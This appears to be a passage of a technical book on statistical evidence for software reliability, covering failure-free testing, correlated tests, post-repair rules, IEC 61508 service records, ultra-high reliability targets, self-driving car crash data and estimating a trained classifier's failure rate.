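With θ = 0.5, x = 0.05 and y = 0.001, the belief that the program is perfect rises from 50% to 51.6% after 1,000 tests and 52.6% after 10,000, and never goes higher. The tests eliminate the 5% of probability above 0.001, but they cannot distinguish a perfect program from one that fails once in a trillion demands. If the assessor can rule out every pfd between zero and 0.001, 10,000 tests raise the belief to 99.995%, but Zhao does not think anyone could reasonably be so sure. When he instead restricted the priors to smooth curves with a single peak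 for the non-zero values, 10,000 tests gave about 84% and 100,000 gave 98%.

A user has little reason to care whether the pfd is zero or one in a trillion, so Zhao's 52.6% is much less alarming than it looks. The worst prior for one question is also generally not the worst for another, so an assessor who uses the posterior from Strigini and Povyakalo's calculation to find, say, a 95% limit on the pfd can't count on the result being conservative.

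### When one test affects the next

All these formulas assume independent tests, but failures can come in clusters. During a flight through bad weather, for example, a program may receive a long series of similar inputs that all trigger the same fault.

Salako and Zhao describe this with a model by Klotz that has one extra number, λ, the probability that a failure is followed by another failure. If λ equals the pfd, the tests are independent. If it is larger, failures cluster, and so do successes. The chance of passing n tests is

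(1 − pfd) × [1 − pfd × (1 − λ)/(1 − pfd)]ⁿ⁻¹.

The fraction in the brackets is the chance that a failure follows a success. It has to fall as λ rises to keep the overall share of failures equal to the pfd. A program with a pfd of 0.001 passes all of the usual 2,302 tests 10% of the time if the tests are independent, 32% if λ = 0.5, and 79% if λ = 0.9. When λ = 0.9, failures come in runs of ten on average, so the runs are a tenth as frequent as independent failures would be, and the tester would need about ten times as many tests for the same confidence. When λ = 1, every test repeats the result of the first, so the program passes 99.9% of the time however many tests there are.

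An assessor will rarely know λ. Salako and Zhao therefore ask for a full prior for the pfd and two further beliefs, the probability that the tests are positively correlated and the probability that they are negatively correlated. Their theorem gives the lowest confidence in a target pfd that is compatible with these beliefs after n successes. Take a target of 0.0001, the assessor with the Beta(1, 10,000) prior, and a 5% suspicion of positive correlation. The theorem gives approximately these values:

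| Tests without failure | Confidence if tests are surely independent | Lowest confidence with 5% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 86% | 79% |
| 20,000 | 95% | 83% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 65% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 17% |

Salako and Zhao prove that, for any continuous prior and even a slight suspicion of positive correlation, confidence rises, peaks and then falls towards zero as successful tests accumulate. A million successes in a row would be surprising even from a program that meets the target, since one with a pfd of 0.00005 would be expected to fail 50 times. They would not be surprising if the tests were so strongly correlated that they all had to give the same result. The suspicion of correlation therefore grows until it outweighs the other explanations. Suspecting negative correlation has no noticeable effect.

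The title of their paper calls the independence assumption unnecessary, and the calculation works without it. However, a very large number of tests can give the assessor high confidence only if the assessor is practically certain that the tests are not positively correlated. The assessor can still use the ordinary formula if the only doubt is about negative correlation, or if the calculation that allows for doubt gives nearly the same answer. In the example, the two answers differed by seven percentage points after 10,000 tests, and whether that matters depends on the decision.

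The fall to zero also depends on a prior that gives no probability to a pfd of exactly zero. A fault-free program passes every test. If the assessor assigns a 50% probability that the program is fault-free and keeps the 5% suspicion, the lowest confidence after an endless run of successes is about 0.5/0.55, or 91%. Salako and Zhao mention preliminary results consistent with this.

Extreme correlation would look much like two ordinary mistakes: an oracle that misses failures, and a set of test cases that are all too easy to pass. Testers can check for the first mistake by running an old version with known faults to see whether the oracle catches them.

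### After a failure and a repair

Suppose the program fails on test 1,000 of a planned 4,602, and a programmer repairs the fault. Mills (1993), in *Zero-Defect Software*, would void the certificate and restart the testing "with no use of previous testing results", as in Littlewood's conservative approach. He had reason to distrust repairs, because at least 15% of those in the data he cites from Adams introduced a new fault.

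Littlewood and Wright show that this rule can be too lenient, even though it gives no credit for the 999 successes. It also ignores the failure, which is evidence against the program and perhaps against the team that wrote it. A team that keeps restarting the same test will eventually pass, even if it never repairs anything. A program with a pfd of exactly 0.001 would pass all 4,602 tests in about one of every 100 attempts.

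The question came up when a utility wanted to demonstrate a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 0.001 for the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. Littlewood and Wright start from the uniform prior and count the results from before and after the repair together, as if the pfd had stayed the same. For 99% confidence, the program needs 4,602 demands in total if none fails, 6,635 if one does, 8,402 if two do and 10,041 if three do. After a failure on test 1,000, the repaired version must pass 5,635 more. If the failure comes on the first test, it must pass 6,634 more. If it comes on test 4,602, the repaired version needs only 2,033 more, less than half the original test.

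They found this last result unsatisfactory for a safety system and proposed a different target. Being 99% sure that the pfd is below 0.001 does not tell the operator how likely the system is to get through its next 1,000 demands, so they set a target for that probability directly. With the uniform prior, 4,602 clean tests give 82%. For a program that runs continuously, the corresponding formula after j failures in a total time t is

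probability of no failure in the next t₀ = [t/(t + t₀)]ʲ⁺¹.

Each failure adds another factor below 1, so the total testing time must grow to compensate. For the reactor software, keeping the 82% takes a total of 9,681 demands after one failure and 14,766 after two. Even a failure on demand 4,602 now means 5,079 further demands. Littlewood and Wright prove that under this rule the next series of demands is always longer than the one that ended in failure, as long as the target covers more than one demand.

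They admit that neither version allows for a repair that makes the program worse. If a repair after a failure on test 4,602 introduces a fault with a pfd of 0.001, the repaired program has a 13% chance of passing the 2,033 tests that the first rule requires, but only a 1% chance of passing Mills's full restart. A cautious buyer could require the larger number of tests. The rule based on survival already requires more tests than a restart in every case.

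For convenience, the testers ran the reactor demands in batches, with all the pipe breaks of one kind together, so the first failure to appear was not necessarily the first in random order. When demands are batched this way, testers have to finish all 4,602 before they count the failures and calculate the length of the next test.

### Service records and IEC 61508

Suppliers of existing software would like to skip the tests and count the hours that customers have already run it. Annex D of IEC 61508-7 gives figures for this. The standard sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels, each with a range of permitted failure probabilities. Daniels and Tudor reproduce the table, and these are its figures for 95% confidence:

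| Level | Permitted pfd | Demands without failure | Permitted dangerous failures per hour | Hours without failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 300 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 3 million |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 3,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 30 million |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 30,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 300 million |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 300,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 3 billion |

Each number is three divided by the strictest value in the range. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, divide by the most lenient value, so their figures are a tenth as large. Annex D is guidance, not a requirement, and says only people competent in statistics should use it. According to Ladkin and Littlewood, assessors nevertheless meet many developers who just want to put in their hours and read off a level.

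They describe a client whose operating system has run for about 100 million hours without a failure of the relevant function. That is more than enough for level 3 by their own table, but only a third of what Annex D requires. They would still reject the claim. A single trial of an operating system includes everything between startup and shutdown, with all the inputs and their timing. Linux does not start from the same state each time, because it uses leftover memory contents to seed its random number generator. The client would also have to show that future inputs will have exactly the same distribution as past ones.

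Ladkin and Littlewood go further and say that exactly the same inputs must occur again. This seems too strong, because the formula only requires past and future inputs to come from the same distribution. The inputs used in random tests of a reactor system may never recur in service either. But their examples show that a small difference in inputs can make a program fail. Some programs have a maintenance mode that a special combination of inputs switches on. If the old customers never sent that combination and the new one occasionally does, the program will stop doing its job, and its earlier hours of use, however many, would have given no warning. In another case, a developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on satellite navigation. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly.

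Failures that customers do not report distort a service record, just as a poor oracle distorts a test. Ladkin and Littlewood therefore require evidence that someone noticed and recorded every failure, including any that another failure may have hidden.

They still want to use statistics, and they think suppliers should routinely demonstrate the reliability of safety software, which IEC 61508 does not require. They also accept some programs that have memory. For example, a program that detects a rapid rise in temperature has to store earlier readings, but an assessor can treat the whole series as one input.

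Daniels and Tudor are more sceptical. They worry about industry pressure to accept off-the-shelf and open-source software in safety-critical systems on the basis of its service record, and they report that an aviation standards committee is already working on guidance for this. They concede that their objection that the chance of success changes might not apply to a simple interlock with no memory, but add that users of other programs can trigger hidden features by accident, such as the flight simulator in Excel 97. A service record also applies to only one version on one kind of hardware, so a supplier who releases monthly updates has to keep starting a new record.

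In practice, the two sides would probably reject many of the same claims, but they differ over what to do next. Daniels and Tudor want mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, supported by testing (Tudor's company develops tools for such proofs). Proof can be wrong too, if the specification or the proof tool is wrong. But it is also the kind of evidence that Strigini and Povyakalo use for their probability of no faults. If a proof and other checks justify a 90% probability of no faults, a year of service without failures supports at least a 97% chance of another such year, provided the version, number of users and kind of use stay the same.

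## How much testing a demanding target needs

The number of failure-free tests needed grows in proportion to the target MTTF, and some industries set targets so strict that testing would take longer than the product stays in use. The usual example is aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per flight hour. It is hard to show that a program meets this limit, but Littlewood and Strigini argue that the limit itself is reasonable. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, a system that just meets it would still have about a one-in-ten chance of causing at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many systems.

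### Ten billion hours

In 1993, two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, argued that no test could show this. Their example is a system that may fail with probability 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour flight. If the failure rate is constant,

MTTF = 10/(−ln(1 − 10⁻⁹)) ≈ 10¹⁰ hours,

or about 1.14 million years. Running n copies at once divides the expected wait for the first failure by n. Ten copies would need 114,000 years and 10,000 copies would need 114. Butler and Finelli say that fault-tolerant systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten.

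A single failure would also give only a very rough estimate of the MTTF. To claim the target with 95% confidence, testers need to run the software for three times the target MTTF without a failure, which would take about 340 years with 10,000 copies. Ten copies that run for a year without failing support a claim, at the same confidence, that the failure rate is no higher than about 3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. This is consistent with the practical limit of 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵ per hour that *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* (Bishop, 2013) reports as a common view.

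### Twenty-three faults to remove

A reliability growth model can predict a longer MTTF than anyone has observed, so Butler and Finelli checked how much testing it would save. They used an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan, who had measured how the failure probability of six programs fell as faults were removed. For program A1, the successive values per input were 0.98, 0.107, 0.0026, 0.0021, 0.0012 and 0.00077. A straight line fitted to their natural logarithms gives

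ln pₖ = 0.2358 − 1.415 × k,

so each repair divides the failure probability by about 4.1. This is the same constant ratio that Cleanroom assumed.

A flight system that handles ten inputs a second receives 360,000 in ten hours. Its permitted failure probability per input is therefore 10⁻⁹/360,000, or 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵. The fitted line first falls below this value at k = 24, so programmers have to find and remove 23 faults. The 23rd causes a failure once in about 10¹⁴ inputs. At ten inputs a second, testers would need about 340,000 years to find it. The results for all six programs were:

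| Program | Each repair divides the failure probability by | Faults to remove | Years to find the last one |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 4.1 | 23 | 340,000 |
| B1 | 3.8 | 25 | 330,000 |
| A2 | 7.4 | 17 | 150,000 |
| B2 | 37 | 9 | 45,000 |
| A3 | 1.7 | 58 | 680,000 |
| B3 | 3.7 | 25 | 530,000 |

The years of testing needed vary much less than the programs do. The last fault that must be removed causes failures only somewhat more often than the target allows, so finding it takes a sizeable part of the target MTTF. Even B2, whose repairs were extraordinarily effective, needs testing for 4% of the 1.14-million-year target.

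The extrapolation also understates how many repairs A1 would need. Much of the slope comes from the first two repairs, which removed faults that made the program fail on nearly every input. A line through the last four values falls by only a third with each repair and reaches the target after nearly 70 repairs.

### When faster tests help

These figures assume that a test takes as long as real use. If testers can run an input in R seconds,

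expected test time = R × (inputs per flight)/(permitted failure probability per flight).

With R = 0.1 seconds, a system that receives ten inputs a second needs 1.14 million years of testing. That falls to 1,900 years for a system that receives one input a minute, 32 years for one input an hour, and 16 months for one input a day. Accelerated testing therefore works for systems that receive inputs rarely and process each one quickly. Butler and Finelli doubted that many real-time systems are like this. A flight control system needs its ten inputs a second, slower systems usually do more computing for each input, and checking an answer can take longer than producing it.

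Computers have since become much faster. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) describes tests of a control algorithm already in service at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. One processor core ran about a million cases a second, but only 320 a second when it also checked the answers. At those speeds, one core would take 11 years to run the 3.6 × 10¹⁴ inputs in Butler and Finelli's example without checking the answers, and about 36,000 years with checking. A data centre with 100,000 cores could run them and check the answers in four months. For a small algorithm whose inputs can be drawn independently, computing time alone no longer makes the target unattainable.

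Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that cheap computing has made more testing feasible, but point out that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test equipment and the oracle can be trusted. A tester who claims a failure probability of 10⁻¹⁵ per input has to be almost certain that no mistake in the simulator would hide a failure. Bishop adds that if the specification omits some feature of the real world, the tests will probably omit it too.

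### Three programs that vote

Engineers protect against hardware failure by installing several copies of a component. They can try the same with software by having separate teams write three versions and using the majority answer. If each version fails once in a million inputs and the failures are independent, two versions fail together with a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹² per input, or 10⁻⁸ per hour at one input a second. A few million tests of each version would then support a claim of a failure rate that low.

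Programs written separately do not fail independently. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program each received a million inputs, and they failed together much more often than independence would imply. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one version fail is more likely to make another fail. Using several versions still improves reliability, but Bishop puts the gain at no more than a factor of 100.

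Testing whether versions of a program fail independently also takes impractically long. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million hours. A century of testing would most likely show no joint failure. The testers might then assume independence and claim a failure rate of 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, more than 300 times lower than the true rate.

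### An even chance of lasting as long again

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993 by asking what a program's past running time says about its future. They start from a vague prior in which all failure rates are equally likely. After a time t₀ without failure, it leads to the same rule for running time as the uniform prior does for separate demands:

probability of no failure in a further time t = t₀/(t₀ + t).

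A program that has run for a year without failing therefore has an even chance of running for another year without failing and a 9% chance of running for ten more. Testers who want an even chance that a program will run for 10⁹ hours without failing must first observe 10⁹ hours of failure-free operation.

The exact figure depends on the vague prior. Another common prior, which gives more weight to low failure rates, leads to an even chance of running without failure for a further three times the length of the test. The difference hardly matters when the test is thousands of times too short.

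An assessor who starts with a more favourable belief can reach a stronger conclusion, but nearly all of that conclusion then comes from the initial belief. Littlewood and Strigini work out what an assessor must believe beforehand to conclude, after a 1,000-hour test, that a program has an even chance of surviving a million hours. In one of their examples, the assessor put the chance at 46% before the test and 50% after it.

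### Deciding without a sufficient test

The aviation standard DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, set no numerical requirement for software errors because the available methods could not give enough confidence. It prescribed good development practice instead. Littlewood and Strigini object that this approach demands a very low failure probability but certifies the software by a method that cannot show it. Even a perfect record for a development method is weak evidence at this level. If all ten earlier products met the target, and the assessor began with no opinion about the method, the next product has an 11/12 chance of meeting it.

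The standards look better in practice than this argument suggests. Bishop calculates that if each of 100 critical systems on every airliner caused a catastrophic failure once in 10,000 hours, there would be about 500,000 fatal accidents a year. The real number, from all causes, is about 40. Avionics software is clearly far more reliable than tests alone could have shown, but this was known only after the aircraft had flown. The accident record also doesn't separate the effect of the standards from that of pilots and backup systems.

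Twenty years after their first paper, Littlewood and Strigini found that others were using their argument to defend the status quo. Those others reasoned that because nobody can demonstrate 10⁻⁹, it must be right to certify software without a number. Some practitioners they respect go further and reject any use of failure probabilities for design faults, because they think it invites self-deception. Littlewood and Strigini reply that choosing between two sets of practices means asking which one leads to fewer accidents, which is a question about probabilities. They also say they never set a fixed limit such as 10⁻⁴ on what testing can show, because that depends on the system and on the resources available for testing.

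Ashmore takes this practical view and recommends quantifying wherever feasible. In his example, a system fails if component C fails, or if the software A and its mechanical backup B both fail. B fails with probability 10⁻² and C with 10⁻⁵. Analysts who cannot estimate the software's failure probability sometimes enter an absurdly small one, such as 10⁻³¹, which makes C seem the only part worth improving. If the evidence supports only 10⁻² for the software, A and B together contribute 10⁻⁴, ten times as much as C, and the money should go to them first. An estimate right to within a factor of ten is enough for this decision.

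Some programs are small enough to test completely. One that takes three 8-bit integers and three yes-or-no flags has 2²⁷ possible inputs, about 134 million, and Ashmore's test system could check them all in under four hours on 32 cores. The result does not depend on the operational profile. However, Ashmore concedes that this approach does not extend to hourly failure rates for software running in real time, where demonstrating even 10⁻⁶ per hour at 99% confidence would take 4.6 million hours of testing.

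In a later paper, Littlewood and Strigini put more weight on evidence that a program has no dangerous faults, which an assessor can combine with test results through conservative Bayesian inference. This suits very strict targets because a program without faults does not fail, however long the fleet flies. If an assessor is justifiably 90% confident that the flight software has no dangerous faults, the chance of any failure over the fleet's life is at most 10%. A failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour gives the same chance in the example of 1,000 aircraft. But if the software does have a dangerous fault, it might fail every month until someone grounds the fleet, whereas a program with a rate of 10⁻⁹ would rarely fail twice.

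Another option is to require less reliability from the software. Under British nuclear guidance from the early 1990s, designers could not assume a probability of failure on demand (pfd) lower than 10⁻⁴ for safety-critical software. Sizewell B's protection system as a whole needed a pfd of 10⁻⁷, so separate equipment had to provide the remaining reliability.

Bishop adds the effect of repairs in service to that of outside protection. Suppose that after each dangerous failure, engineers have a probability p_fix of finding and correcting the fault. It then causes 1/p_fix failures on average before it is gone. If a share p_acc of those failures leads to an accident, N dangerous faults cause at most

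expected accidents = N × p_acc/p_fix

over the whole life of the fleet. The failure rate does not appear in the formula, provided the fleet stays on the ground until each attempt at repair is finished. In Bishop's example, the software has one dangerous fault, engineers fix it after one failure in ten, and pilots or backup systems prevent an accident in 999 failures out of 1,000. The fleet can expect ten failures and 0.01 accidents. If it keeps flying during repairs that take three months, and the fault causes a failure every 10,000 hours, the expected number of accidents rises to 0.021.

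Bishop divides this by 16 million hours of use and gets 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ accidents per hour, close to the aviation target. But his own formula gives only 7.9 million hours for a fleet that grows by ten units a month for five years, with each unit in use 60% of the time. That makes the rate about 2.6 × 10⁻⁹, still nearly 40 times lower than the 10⁻⁷ he calculates without repairs.

The argument depends on estimates of the number of dangerous faults and the chance of diagnosing them. It also averages the risk over many years, so the first passengers bear more of it than later ones. Bishop acknowledges that regulators do not currently accept such arguments and suggests using his to support a claim that the software has no faults.

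### Self-driving cars and 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock, of the research organisation RAND, applied the formula for failure-free testing to self-driving cars in 2016. American roads had 32,719 deaths in 2013 over nearly 3 trillion miles, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a car does no worse, it has to drive

n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

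without a death, as *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years. At the time, according to Fortune (2016), no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles.

The distance is a minimum, because even a car twice as safe as human drivers has only a 22% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death. Estimating the death rate to within 20% requires data on about 96 deaths, or nearly 9 billion miles at the human rate. Injury rates need much less testing. Human drivers cause 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough.

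Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in five American metropolitan areas, had reached 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated. In March it had reported 220.6 million. At the national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the full 271.3 million miles. Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries because it considers the mileage too small for a significant comparison of deaths alone.

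The table compares Waymo's crashes with those expected from human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The crash counts are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The intervals are exact Poisson intervals for Waymo's crashes, assuming the human rate is known.

| Crashes with | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
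| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% (85% to 99%) |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% (77% to 85%) |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% (79% to 85%) |

This is strong evidence that the service has had fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. Such rates can change a lot while there are few crashes. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, reported 0.41 injury crashes per million miles after 7.14 million miles. That rate was based on about three crashes, so its 95% interval ran from 0.09 to 1.2, and the rate is now 0.67.

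When Waymo's total was about 170 million miles, Hawkins reported that some safety advocates called its data incomplete. Waymo itself lists several gaps. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, and Waymo lacks the mileage figures needed to calculate a rate for sober, attentive ones. The comparison also leaves out freeways and does not adjust for the time of day. But human drivers fail to report many crashes. Waymo corrects for this only in the row for any injury, so the other two rows probably make humans look safer than they are.

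Serious crashes also count only after a police report confirms them. Three have counted so far, and two more would lower the reduction from 95% to 91%. Waymo does the analysis itself, but it must report its crashes to the US road safety regulator and publishes the data for others to check. A peer-reviewed version, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers the first 56.7 million miles.

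### After an update

Waymo pools the miles driven by all its software releases. It defends this as normal in car safety research, because smaller subsets of the data have less statistical power. The total is the right figure for judging the service so far, but future passengers will ride with the newest release.

Littlewood's conservative approach counts only the miles since the last software change, which discards almost all the miles driven. Waymo drove about 17 million miles a month in the spring of 2026. If it released new software every month, a month without a serious crash would show only that the rate was below 0.18 per million miles, hardly better than the human rate of 0.21. Pooling miles across releases makes a worse release hard to detect. If the next release caused serious crashes as often as human drivers do, a month of driving with it would lower the reported reduction in serious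 crashes only from 95% to about 89%.

Less serious crashes give an earlier warning. At the present rate, Waymo can expect about 11 injury crashes a month, and a release that doubled the rate would raise that to about 23. The warning is useful only if a change that makes serious crashes more likely also makes less serious ones more likely.

An assessor can carry over part of the old evidence by stating how likely it is that the update made nothing worse. Strigini and Povyakalo's worst-case calculation for fault-free programs can be adapted for this. Suppose the old release drove 200 million miles without a certain kind of failure, and the assessor is 90% sure that the new one is no worse, whatever the old rate was. In the other 10% of cases, the new release may have any failure rate q, and the assessor assumes the least favourable. With the vague prior for the old release, the chance that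 the new one drives m million miles without this failure, after s million without it, is at least the lowest value over q of

[0.9 × 200/(200 + s + m) + 0.1 × exp(−q(s + m))]/[0.9 × 200/(200 + s) + 0.1 × exp(−qs)].

Before the new release has driven any miles, its chance of covering 20 million without failure is at least 0.9 × 200/220, or 82%. Once it has done so, its chance of covering another 20 million without failure is at least 89%. That second chance would be 50% if testing had started afresh with the new release, and 92% if the update were fully trusted.

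The assessor still has to justify the 90%. Littlewood and Strigini mention evidence that some large programs reach a stage where a correction is as likely to make them worse as better. Waymo evaluates every release against acceptance criteria before using it. The most direct support for such a figure would be a record of how often releases met their acceptance criteria but later turned out worse than their predecessors.

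### In a new city

Crash records from existing cities also only partly predict what will happen in a new one. Waymo's injury crashes range from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human rate ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo's rate is 90% below the human rate in San Francisco but only 65% below it in Los Angeles. Waymo's own rate, which varies less, is probably a better starting point for forecasting injury crashes in a sixth city than the average reduction of 82%.

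Each new city starts with little evidence of its own. In Atlanta, Waymo reports 100% fewer serious crashes because it has had none in 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 over that distance, and a service no safer than they are would have a 15% chance of having none. The results from the other cities make luck a much less likely explanation. In all five cities, Waymo's rate of injury crashes is less than half the human rate. If the cities are treated as independent trials, Littlewood and Strigini's formula for development methods gives a 6/7 chance that the same will be true in the next city.

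That calculation assumes the sixth city is drawn from the same population as the first five, none of which gets much snow. Suppose 5% of the miles in the new city are on snow, and Waymo has driven a million miles on snow elsewhere without a serious crash. If we leave aside the three serious crashes Waymo has had, Bishop and Povyakalo's bound for a changed profile is 3 × 0.05/1 million, or 0.15 serious crashes per million miles, somewhat below the human rate of 0.21. With only 100,000 miles on snow, the bound is 1.5, about seven times the human rate, however many miles the fleet has driven on dry roads.

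## Estimating the failure rate of a trained classifier

Crash counts measure a whole vehicle on the road. Before release, engineers may also want the failure rate of one trained part, such as the network that recognises traffic signs. This network is a *classifier*, a program that gives every input one label from a fixed list. Its developers train it rather than write rules for choosing the label. They collect examples labelled by people, and a training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers, often millions of them, until its answers mostly agree with those labels.

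In software reliability terms, classifying one image is a demand, and a wrong label is a failure. A classifier's pfd is usually far higher than a reactor engineer would accept. The most accurate classifier in the experiments below mislabels 95 images in 10,000, so its MTTF is about 105 images.

### What training changes

A payroll program has a specification that gives the correct deduction for every employee. No one can write a specification of which arrangements of pixels show a stop sign, so in practice the correct answer is whatever label a person would give. Using a person as the test oracle makes each test expensive and some verdicts wrong. If half of all readers take a smudged digit for a 4 and half for a 9, it is unclear what would count as a failure.

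Photographs also have no natural list of operations like the one Musa wrote for Fone Follower. Engineers can sort them by weather or time of day, but *Operation is the hardest teacher* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2021) points out that it is hard to find classes of input within which a network behaves uniformly. Engineers do often have an *operational dataset*, a large pool of unlabelled images from the place where the classifier will work. Drawing at random from this pool amounts to drawing from the operational profile without writing it down.

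Retraining a classifier can change every number in the network, whereas a programmer who corrects the tax code deduction changes a few lines. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes two classifiers trained on CIFAR10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. One was trained in the usual way and the other so that slight disturbances of an image would not change its label. The first mislabelled 8.5% of the test images and the second 16.3%, so at least 7.7% of the test images were labelled correctly by the first and wrongly by the second. Reliability growth models are therefore of little use for retrained classifiers, and Littlewood's conservative approach to repaired programs suits them better.

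### Dividing the inputs into cells

To get more out of the labels a team already has, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, test the classifier on many slightly altered versions of each known input and weight the results by how often such inputs occur in use. The method's main example is a challenge from Siemens Mobility, in which the inputs are points in a unit square, each with one of two labels. Dong and colleagues later extended the method.

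The method starts by dividing the square into cells so small that all points in a cell should have the same true label. This relies on the observation that real images with different true labels are always at least some minimum distance apart, where distance is the largest difference in any one coordinate. Zhao and colleagues estimated this minimum as 0.004013 from the closest pair of differently labelled points, and chose cells with sides of 0.004, which makes 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells.

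They then estimate the probability that an input from use falls in each cell, using *kernel density estimation*, which places a smooth bump on every data point and averages the bumps. A cell's probability is the height of the resulting surface at the cell's centre multiplied by the cell's area. To see how uncertain these estimates are, they redraw the data at random many times and refit the surface.

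Next they sample points evenly within each cell and calculate the share that the classifier mislabels. They take the cell's true label from the data points in it. If those points have different labels, they treat the whole cell as mislabelled. If the cell has no data, they treat the classifier's most frequent label there as the true one. Finally, they multiply each cell's probability by its share of mislabelled points and add the products, as in the weighted sum over classes of input.

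Suppose only three cells cover everything that a traffic light classifier will see, and the testers sample 1,000 points in each:

| Cell | Share of use (standard error) | Points mislabelled | Contribution to the pfd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red light, clear air | 0.70 (0.02) | 1 | 0.0007 |
| Green light, clear air | 0.25 (0.02) | 20 | 0.0050 |
| Red light in fog | 0.05 (0.01) | 300 | 0.0150 |

The pfd is 0.0207, an MTTF of about 48 lights. For the uncertainty, the method treats all the estimates as independent. If a cell has share s and failure probability q, with variances V(s) and V(q), the variance of their product is

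q² × V(s) + s² × V(q) + V(s) × V(q).

Adding this up over the three cells gives a standard error of 0.0034, so the 97.5% upper limit on the pfd is 0.0207 + 1.96 × 0.0034, or about 0.027. Nearly four-fifths of the variance comes from not knowing exactly how common fog is, so sampling more points inside the cells would hardly reduce the standard error.

### Images with thousands of dimensions

The number of cells becomes unmanageable when the inputs are images. Images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, have 784 pixels each. Dividing each pixel's range into just two equal parts would create 2⁷⁸⁴ cells, a number with 237 digits.

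Zhao and colleagues therefore compress the images first. They train a *variational autoencoder*, in which one network reduces an image to a few numbers and another rebuilds the image from them. Eight numbers describe a digit and 16 describe a CIFAR10 photograph. They estimate the density and define the cells in this compressed space. They sample from full images, in a small neighbourhood around each rebuilt one, because a disturbance that fools a classifier is usually a change to the pixels. Even with the compression, they could evaluate only the most probable cells, 170,000 for the digits and 23,000 for the photographs. At 6.74 seconds per cell, the photographs would take one machine about 43 hours, but the method requires no new labels.

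These are the results, with the share of test examples each classifier got wrong. The second and third datasets are artificial sets of points like the Siemens one.

| Dataset | Error on test examples | Estimated pfd | 97.5% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens points | 0.0180 | 0.00489 | 0.00490 |
| Sparse points | 0.0800 | 0.00829 | 0.00832 |
| Dense points | 0.0079 | 0.00525 | 0.00525 |
| MNIST digits | 0.0235 | 0.0365 | – |
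| CIFAR10 photographs | 0.0853 | 0.2344 | – |

Dong and colleagues adapted the procedure for images. They rebuild each image in the dataset, draw some of the rebuilt images at random, test the classifier near each one, and average the results, weighted by the estimated densities. This also gives an upper limit on the failure rate for images, though a rather loose one for the digits. They applied the procedure to a simulated underwater vehicle that must recognise six objects in a tank, and to a real wheeled robot that reads traffic signs.

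### Where the cell estimates go wrong

The method assumes that the dataset represents use. If it does, the error on test examples is already an unbiased estimate of the pfd, and the cell estimate should roughly agree with it. For the sparse points, the cell estimate is nearly ten times lower than the test error, and even its upper limit is far below that error. If the true pfd were 0.0083, fewer than one in 100,000 test sets of only 100 points would show an error of 8%.

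Dong and colleagues attribute the low figures for points to the robustness of these classifiers. But a classifier can be robust and still wrong, like the one Zhao and colleagues mention that answers "dog" to every input, however disturbed. If a classifier mislabels a whole region whose cells contain no data, its own votes serve as the "true" labels, so the region appears to have no errors. This effect probably accounts for much of the gap.

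For images, the estimates may instead be too high, and for CIFAR10 the estimate is 2.7 times the test error. Sampling evenly around an image adds a kind of pixel noise that a real camera may seldom produce, so the estimate partly measures how the classifier handles noise. An assessor cannot assume that the estimate is too high or too low without knowing which effect is stronger.

The upper limits for the points are also much too tight, less than 0.4% above the estimates. If the errors in the 62,500 cells were independent, most would cancel out. But each bump in the density estimate for the Siemens points is 0.2 wide, or 50 cells, so neighbouring cells share nearly the same error. If the errors moved together in blocks of 50 × 50 cells, they would contribute 50 times as much to the standard error. The column of variances that Dong and colleagues print fits the upper limits only if it holds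 standard deviations. If it holds variances, the limit for the sparse points would be 0.0156, still only a fifth of the test error.

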